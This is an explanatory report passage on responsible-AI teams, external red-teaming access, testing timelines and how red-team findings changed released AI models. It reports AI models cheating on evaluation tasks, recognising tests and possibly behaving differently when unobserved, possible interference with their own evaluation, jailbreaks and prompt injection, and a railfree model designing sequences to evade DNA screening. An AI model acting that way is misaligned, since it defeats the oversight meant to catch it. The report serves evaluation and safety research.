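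Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four participants refused to be recorded. The sample may therefore leave out people with the most damaging stories, as well as satisfied employees who had no reason to speak. One participant had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected that he would have to expose any problem found near launch, without protection.

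Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. The organisations most often acted only under outside pressure, especially from damaging news coverage. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model heading for release, and their findings led companies to create full-time teams. This is another example of reverse causation, because the bias problems led to the teams.

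Conditions have improved since those interviews. Deng and colleagues found that from 2023 onwards more companies had specialist roles, routine fairness tests and regular documentation. In one study they reviewed, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But skills have lagged behind, and some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair.

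Few of these studies follow a concern all the way to the released product. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. An auditor who saw 19 out of 20 recommendations adopted could have given the same answer, so the figure doesn't measure how many recommendations clients ignored. A better measure would be the share of changes reviewers required in a year that were in the product at launch and still there six months later.

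Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research on generative AI and on frontier developers, where the pace and stakes may change how teams work. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry but have an employer with an interest in the subject. Their conclusions are not flattering to technology companies, though.

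### Surveys that link stronger programmes to better results

Consulting firms have tried to connect responsible AI with business results. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. The 34% difference could mean, for example, that 60% of executives at companies with monitoring reported improved revenue growth, compared with 45% at companies without it.

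The same executives reported both the safeguards and the benefits, so someone proud of their company's AI might give generous answers about both. A profitable company can also more easily afford monitoring. EY describes the link as a correlation in its press release, but EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* tells executives to adopt more of these measures to increase the return on their AI investments.

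EY also found that companies with defined responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. EY's list of risks includes breaking AI regulations and harming the company's sustainability goals as well as biased output, so a company could score better without making its product safer for customers. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks averaged 4.5 of the 10 correct controls, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. However, only 12% of executives could match the right controls to five AI risks, so their reports about their own companies' controls may be unreliable.

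Reported rates of AI incidents depend heavily on how surveys define an incident. In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI risks. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, based on a survey of 1,500 senior executives in March and April 2025, found that 95% had experienced at least one problematic AI incident. In McKinsey's survey, about 8% of organisations reported AI-related incidents. Differences in companies and dates are unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the surveys were probably counting different things.

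Infosys claims that leaders in responsible AI can expect 39% lower financial losses. It scored companies on its own benchmark, and only 25 of the 1,500 met the standard for a leader. With so few leaders, one bad incident could change the result. The average company in the survey lost about $800,000 over two years. If the leaders averaged 39% less, or $488,000, an extra loss of $7.8 million at one of them would raise their average to $800,000.

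The claim in Infosys's report also changes, from lower losses in the summary to a lower cost per incident in the main text. A company whose incidents cost less can still lose as much if it has more of them. Five incidents at $61,000 each cost $305,000, slightly more than three at $100,000. This may be happening here, because Infosys reports that companies with higher scores had experienced five or more incidents on average, against three or fewer types of incident among those with lower scores. It adds that the highest scorers had fewer types.

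As responsible-AI teams grew, the share of AI projects that succeeded fell from 24% to 21%. Companies with more than 25 responsible-AI staff also had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Success here means a successful deployment, so the rate measures little about safety. Stopping a dangerous but profitable project, for example, would lower the rate even though it prevented harm.

Companies with the largest teams also ran 24% more AI projects than those with medium-sized teams and 1.5 times as many as those with the smallest. If the 16% refers to total losses per company, the companies with the largest teams lost between 6% and 23% less per project. Infosys adds that larger teams detect more incidents, which is another case of detection bias. Larger companies also have larger teams, so even losses per project cannot isolate the reviewers' effect.

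All three firms have a commercial interest in the answer. EY and McKinsey advise companies on AI, and Infosys uses its report to promote tools and consulting that help clients become "RAI leaders". This makes independent access to their data more important, though it doesn't make their figures false. Their surveys show what executives believe and which practices they report, but the links with lower losses are weak evidence that a bigger or better responsible-AI team would make a particular product safer.

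### When companies cut or lost their teams

If these teams make products safer, a company that cuts one should eventually see its products become less safe. Several companies have disbanded or shrunk such teams, but each was changing other things at the same time, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate.

Google's Ethical AI team lost both of its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company, and put its responsible-AI work under a new leader.

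Google released its Bard chatbot to the public two years later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar and that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a review that judged it unready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that she had told senior leaders about the risks. Google had kept its own chatbot from the general public for more than a year, even after the turmoil in the Ethical AI team. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which put Google under intense pressure to respond. Competition therefore explains the timing of Bard's release better than the loss of the two leaders does.

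The departures may also have discouraged other staff from raising concerns. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as evidence of the personal risk in AI ethics work, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Concerns that employees never raised would be almost impossible to find in a company's records.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers turn the company's AI principles into product features. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven in October 2022, and that Microsoft had then laid off the rest. Former members said they had warned that an image generator could harm artists. They said Microsoft began testing it publicly without the protections they had proposed. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to the concerns.

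Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, after the large cut to the team and shortly before the final layoffs. In long conversations the chatbot threatened some users and declared love for others, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. Shrinking the team may have made such a failure more likely. But the chatbot also used a new, more capable OpenAI model, and Microsoft was racing Google to release it. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and its company-wide rules, but it lost one of its links between principles and product design.

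OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in May 2024 after less than a year. Leike wrote on leaving that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups, and its board set up a safety committee later that month. The team studied future AI systems, so even a serious loss to its research probably would not have shown in the products of 2024. By the time of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI had changed its models, staff and safety rules several times, so nobody can tell whether the old team would have prevented it.

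In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users soon created huge numbers of sexualised images of women without their consent, and some of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

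CNN reported in January 2026 that several people had left xAI's small safety team in the preceding weeks. An unnamed source also told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok. If that is right, his views could have caused both the departures and the weak safeguards, and keeping those employees might have changed little. The new editing feature had also made abuse much easier, and the network it ran on had cut its own safety staff since 2022.

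Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, governments had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. These changes are evidence that xAI could strengthen its safeguards quickly once it chose to.

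In each of these cases, a company lost safety staff or gave them less influence while under pressure to release products, and that pressure alone could have caused harm. A more convincing test would compare similar products at one company where only some lost their reviewers and launch schedules stayed the same.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, a technology news site. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. In principle, moving staff from a central team into product groups might have brought reviewers into earlier design decisions.

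In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

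People whose jobs included preventing harm had reportedly reviewed and approved the rules, so a lack of specialists is not the only cause of unsafe products. More reviewers or a mandatory approval step would not have helped if the people with authority had applied the same standard. The document stated that its examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable answers. Reviewers may have been deciding what counted as a violation, which can make a bad answer look acceptable as long as a worse one is forbidden.

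The approvals do not show whether anybody objected, how much time the reviewers had, or whether the old central team would have decided differently. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the examples about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In 2019, some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had also described using the prospect of press exposure to win arguments in meetings, by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

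## How external red teams work and how long they get

Responsible-AI staff depend on their employer for pay, promotion and access to meetings. External red teamers face fewer of these pressures but still depend on the developer for access to the model.

### From choosing risks to recording faults

OpenAI has worked with external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how it runs a campaign. OpenAI's staff first choose which risks to test, because they have seen the early results and have expectations about where the model will improve. For GPT-4 they concentrated on natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, and for DALL-E 3 on misinformation and biased images. Red teamers can add risks later, but if nobody at OpenAI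 foresees a danger, the team may not include a specialist to look for it.

The staff then recruit individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, or open the test to the public and offer prizes. They look for the right mix of professions, languages and home countries. Many smaller companies can't afford to do this on the same scale. The work can also harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

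Testers may get the ordinary chat product, which shows them what users will encounter, or a direct connection that lets their programs send prompts. Some receive a list of threats to test for, while others explore as they like. They record each finding as a prompt and the model's answer, usually with a risk category, a severity rating and notes.

OpenAI's staff then decide whether each answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Employees therefore determine whether a behaviour that worries outsiders counts as a fault. Staff can also turn the prompts into an automatic test for later models, so that work from one campaign is reused over several releases.

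### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

A model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards need different tests, though people often call any test by outsiders "red-teaming". SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. It began with a capability evaluation, in which the model worked through fixed sets of questions and tasks. The later version scored 52% on 322 questions about practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

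SecureBio also had three scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions of the model, judging how much the answers would help someone do dangerous work. It usually kept to general guidance, but a harmless-sounding reason for asking sometimes weakened its refusals.

Red-teaming in the narrower sense means a determined effort to break a model's safeguards. SecureBio did not attempt this systematically with GPT-5.5, and was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. Someone who heard only that outside biologists had tested the model could easily overestimate how much those biologists knew about its safeguards.

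Some outsiders review a developer's methods without running the tests themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI had assessors check its methods and results over several weeks. Such a review can expose a weak argument or a badly designed test, but reviewers who rely on the developer's data may not notice what is missing from it.

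### What access changes

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to fix problems, but the results may no longer apply at launch. Results from the final version are more relevant, but there may be little time left to act on them.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks on their own, published a dated log of its two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. All the results METR published were collected after the warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early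 checkpoint, so it had far less than two weeks of usable testing time.

Testers also need to know which safeguards are on. A developer can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and can also supply a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no trained refusals either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes asking a model to design genetic sequences to get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The railfree version evaded one commercial tool in most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for launch refused the task.

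SecureBio found the ability only because it tested the railfree version, and it had to test the launch version too to learn whether customers would be able to use that ability. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group, SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards on another set of prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best performers refuse more than 90%.

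Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read it may see why a model succeeded or failed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, such as exploiting a bug in a test instead of solving the problem.

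Undetected cheating can make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

Background documents can rule out explanations that testing alone leaves open. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model. Among other things, OpenAI said it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR accepted these answers without checking them independently, so its conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's honesty and knowledge.

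All of this is still what researchers call black-box access, in which a tester sends prompts and reads what comes back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with grey-box access, which reveals part of the model's internal workings or lets testers retrain it on their own data, and white-box access, which reveals everything. A grey-box tester may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a dangerous one-word answer has a probability of 0.1%, the tester can read that number instead of asking the question thousands of times to estimate it.

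Studies cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggest that tests limited to a model's outputs detect too few risks. But developers have reason to be cautious about giving testers more access, because outsiders can use the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs to work out details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can limit this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or inviting testers to their offices.

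### Payment and confidentiality

OpenAI offers its assessors money or free use of its models, and some decline. A favourable finding earns them nothing extra, but any assessor, paid or unpaid, needs another invitation to test the next model. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access is also valuable because it can give testers a head start in their own research or business.

Some external testers have much closer ties to the developer. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its testers were therefore not independent, though they may have done excellent work.

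Confidentiality terms determine what the public learns. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which require them to keep confidential, among other things, the outputs of any model version that is not public on the proposed publication date. A launch can therefore free an assessor to discuss the launched version. Testing a version without safeguards reveals the most about a model's dangers, but companies rarely release such versions, so the findings can remain confidential and the developer has the most control over what assessors publish about them.

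OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluations as "robust formal oversight".

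METR's account is reassuring about these two reports, but it cannot show how OpenAI would treat a finding that threatened a launch, or whether assessors avoid topics they expect to cause trouble. OpenAI's newer agreement with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, has stronger written terms because it limits the redactions OpenAI may request.

### How long testers get

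No public register records how long outsiders test each model. miclchen compiled the published figures with help from Claude Opus 4.6, checked some of them and advised readers to consult the originals. The table gives six examples, with approximate weekday counts. Two are from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays | Source |
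|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen; METR also gives a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | Anthropic's system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) |
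| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | SecureBio |

These periods do not all measure the same thing. SecureBio's eight days are how long it had access, whereas METR's three weeks are how long it spent evaluating GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. The units can also be unclear. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

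The table also includes only models with a published figure, so it may not represent normal practice. METR and SecureBio, for example, published detailed descriptions of their access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, but didn't say how long that access lasted. Still, the short periods in the table are consistent with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

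The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but the wording allows exceptions. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, about three quarters of that period. SecureBio had less than a third of it with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15%.

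A shorter test may be enough when a model has changed little and the evaluator has its tests ready. But AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluators often need 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. They can find the obvious faults but will probably miss some others.

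Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. A model can also change enough in 20 business days that the tested version differs from the released one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi estimates that Anthropic releases a model every month or two, so four weeks of testing could take up at least half the time between releases, though he still considers a few days too short.

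### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo had less than 12 days for testing.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misalignment. But the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret, because it might behave differently with real users. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

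UK AISI tested whether an early version of the same model would sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked it to judge a single conversation, it recognised the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. So a model that mentions tests less often may still be better at recognising them.

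More time would have let Apollo build its experiments, though nobody knows whether they would have answered the question. Anthropic disclosed that its own staff, also "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for testing it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation this way, but did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6.

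Apollo declined to give a verdict, and Anthropic published Apollo's reasons. This counts in favour of the arrangement, because an assessor that must give a verdict after a few days may turn weak evidence into reassurance. The release still went ahead without the evidence that Apollo might have provided.

### How many tries it takes to find a rare failure

Testers' chance of seeing a rare failure at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of failure on each try. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of at least one success. If a model fails harmfully once in every 1,000 tries on average, testers have a 39% chance of seeing the failure in 500 tries, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Once the model is public, the same fault would appear about 1,000 times in a million tries.

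If SecureBio's scientists had sent one prompt every three minutes during their 22 hours with GPT-5.5, they would have sent 440. By this formula, they would have had a 36% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

The formula also shows why a clean result doesn't rule out a problem. METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. If such signs occurred in 3.6% of records, a random sample of 81 would still contain none about 5% of the time. METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

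Automation makes it easy to run many tests, but the tests are often not independent. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, which would almost certainly reveal a one-in-1,000 failure if the queries were independent. But they came from only about 750 starting instructions. If only one situation in 1,000 triggers the failure, a test of 750 different situations has a 53% chance of including one that triggers it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

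Testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. METR's automated monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of a model planning to underperform. At that detection rate, testers making 3,000 independent tries would have a 91% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries, compared with 95% if they recognised every failure.

The formula fits skilled testers less well because they target their attempts. A virologist may know which questions a filter is likely to misclassify, and a hacker who gets half of a forbidden answer will work on the prompt that produced it. If experience raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 20, 60 independent attempts give the same 95% chance of at least one success as 3,000 random ones. A week spent learning a model's weak points can therefore help more than a week of extra prompts. Very short access is also a problem because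 it may end just as testers start to target their attempts well.

Testers who aim their prompts at suspected weaknesses can send hundreds and still miss a danger if they all share a wrong idea about where it lies. If they find one fault in 60 targeted attempts, that doesn't mean one in 60 ordinary conversations will go wrong, so the developer has to estimate the risk to users separately.

Failures are harder to find when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 45.5% of them, the rate UK AISI measured when it asked Opus 4.6 directly. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 real conversations would then appear about once in 1,800 test conversations, and testers would need about 5,500 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model misbehaved only when it was sure that nobody would catch it, as UK AISI warns a model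 might, even a million test conversations could fail to reveal the problem.

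## What red-team findings have changed in released systems

When outsiders find a fault, users are safer only if the developer repairs it, somebody checks the repair, and people use the repaired version. Developers rarely report all three steps for a single fault. OpenAI and Anthropic published two of the fuller accounts in September 2025, describing their work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

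### Fixes that developers credit to outside testers

CAISI's clearest success involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI studied an early version, then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, these would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. With more work, it built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

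This account includes a specific finding, a quick repair and a change to a product already in use, but no retest. OpenAI gives the attack's success rate before the repair but not after, so readers have to take the company's word that the repair worked. The case also supports giving testers more time, because CAISI would have reported two apparently harmless bugs if it had stopped at its first conclusion.

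From May 2025 until GPT-5 launched in August, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, then attacked them again after OpenAI strengthened them. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions on many different forbidden requests. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous text.

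UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they finished. UK AISI could keep testing because OpenAI had switched off its bans, and it could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which a criminal could not.

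OpenAI "triaged" all the reports, meaning it assessed them and decided what to do, and says that "some" led to each kind of repair. It doesn't say how many of the faults it fixed, so nobody outside the company can work out how many remained when ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 launched.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar rounds of testing. Both government bodies attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for misuse. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. This is the strongest claim of outside influence in either company's account, because a redesign may also stop related attacks that nobody has tried. But Anthropic doesn't report how often attacks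 succeeded before or after the change, and it was still working on another jailbreak when it published the account.

The two governments have endorsed these accounts but added little to them. AISI welcomed the companies' posts, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the posts describe concrete improvements resulting from CAISI's research. Both agencies confirm that the testing took place but refer readers to the companies for details, so the evidence about how much it improved the products comes from the developers.

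Outside expertise can also lead to a new safeguard. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions. The company now runs it on conversations with Claude and says early data suggest it works well.

### A 2026 system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has far more figures than the 2025 accounts, but how they relate to outside findings is less clear. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model's safeguards before launch. OpenAI counted a jailbreak as serious if it unlocked behaviour that company policy forbids and left the model able to do the forbidden task well, since some jailbreaks also make a model less capable. None of the four found a serious jailbreak, so OpenAI had none from their tests to fix.

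The outside testers didn't find a serious jailbreak, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI doesn't say whether these jailbreaks would have met the criteria it set for the outsiders. The internal attackers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's confidential policies. They also had a lot of computing power, and running Astra for just one part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The outsiders could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which is more than a customer sees but less than an employee does. They may have failed partly because their access was more limited.

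SecureBio's tests are the closest the card comes to showing a finding, a fix and a retest. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of high-risk biology requests. OpenAI then improved its training in areas where earlier models had been weak. When SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9%. The share of high-risk requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%.

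The improvement came with more mistaken refusals. Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new training came after SecureBio's earlier result and may have been a response to it, but OpenAI doesn't say so and might have made the same changes anyway.

### Are safeguards getting stronger?

UK AISI has measured safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI still bypassed every system it tested, and the strength of protection varied widely.

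Measuring how long experts take to find a new jailbreak shows whether the safeguards as a whole have improved, while replaying old attacks shows only whether repairs have lasted. Suppose testers report 12 jailbreaks, each of which took about four hours to find, and the developer blocks all of them. A replay would show a perfect result, but if new testers can find a thirteenth in four hours, the system is no harder to break than before. OpenAI used both methods for Astra, and its replays showed no material weakening.

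The time experts need to jailbreak a system also depends on their skill and tools, since they learn from every test and build better tools. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If its testers now use this technique, they could need fewer hours even if safeguards are as strong as before.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra show much larger gains. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect customers. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model in the same family as Astra.

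| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

These figures exaggerate the progress. OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would get past its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. A newer model would look better on those prompts even if it were no safer overall. Astra's training also included attacks written by some of the same attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and still reports high refusal rates.

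OpenAI also changed much else between the two models. It changed the mix of data in the first stage of training and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and it added new training against jailbreaks. Much of its training against hidden instructions relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built itself. GPT-6 Sol also improved greatly, although OpenAI gave it the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. This suggests that much of the gain came from training methods OpenAI applied across the family. Outside red teams may have contributed examples or ideas to that training, but the published figures don't show how much of the gain was due to them.

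To measure that share, a developer could train two copies of a model, using the outsiders' findings for only one, and have a new team attack both. This would be expensive for a frontier model but much cheaper for a classifier, which is usually far smaller. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a comparison in its account of the government testing.

### Competitions and Microsoft's 100 products

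Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a developer could hire. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers published their report in 2024, too late to influence the release of those models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Bigger and more capable models were not much harder to break. This suggests that safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable, which matters for interpreting Astra's results.

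A competition can affect later releases if its organisers keep the attacks. Gray Swan, which ran that contest, built a test from 1,810 attacks submitted to its competitions in early 2026. All are prompt injections, the hidden instructions that Microsoft tested for in Browse with Copilot. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra with its safeguards on. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 33 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 117 against Astra, for an even chance of at least one success.

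The real numbers will differ because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. But this is better evidence than OpenAI's own jailbreak scores, since an outside company supplied the attacks and measured a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Its weakness is that the attacks predate Astra, and an attacker who could study Astra might do better.

Anthropic has used public attacks to compare versions of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company let the public attack a more usable version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Comparisons of safeguards should therefore report harmless refusals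 as well as successful attacks, because a developer can easily improve one by worsening the other.

Microsoft's internal red team has tested a wider range of products than most outsiders have. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. They also advise testers to examine the whole product, since an old flaw in ordinary software can do as much damage as a fault in the model. The attack CAISI discovered in ChatGPT Agent supports this advice, because it depended partly on conventional security flaws.

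Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks take more effort, because they don't expect anyone to make a system completely secure. The time UK AISI's experts need for an attack directly measures that effort. But the paper, which covers 100 products, presents lessons and case studies and doesn't count how many faults product groups fixed, so we can't learn from it how often a finding led to a change.

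### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

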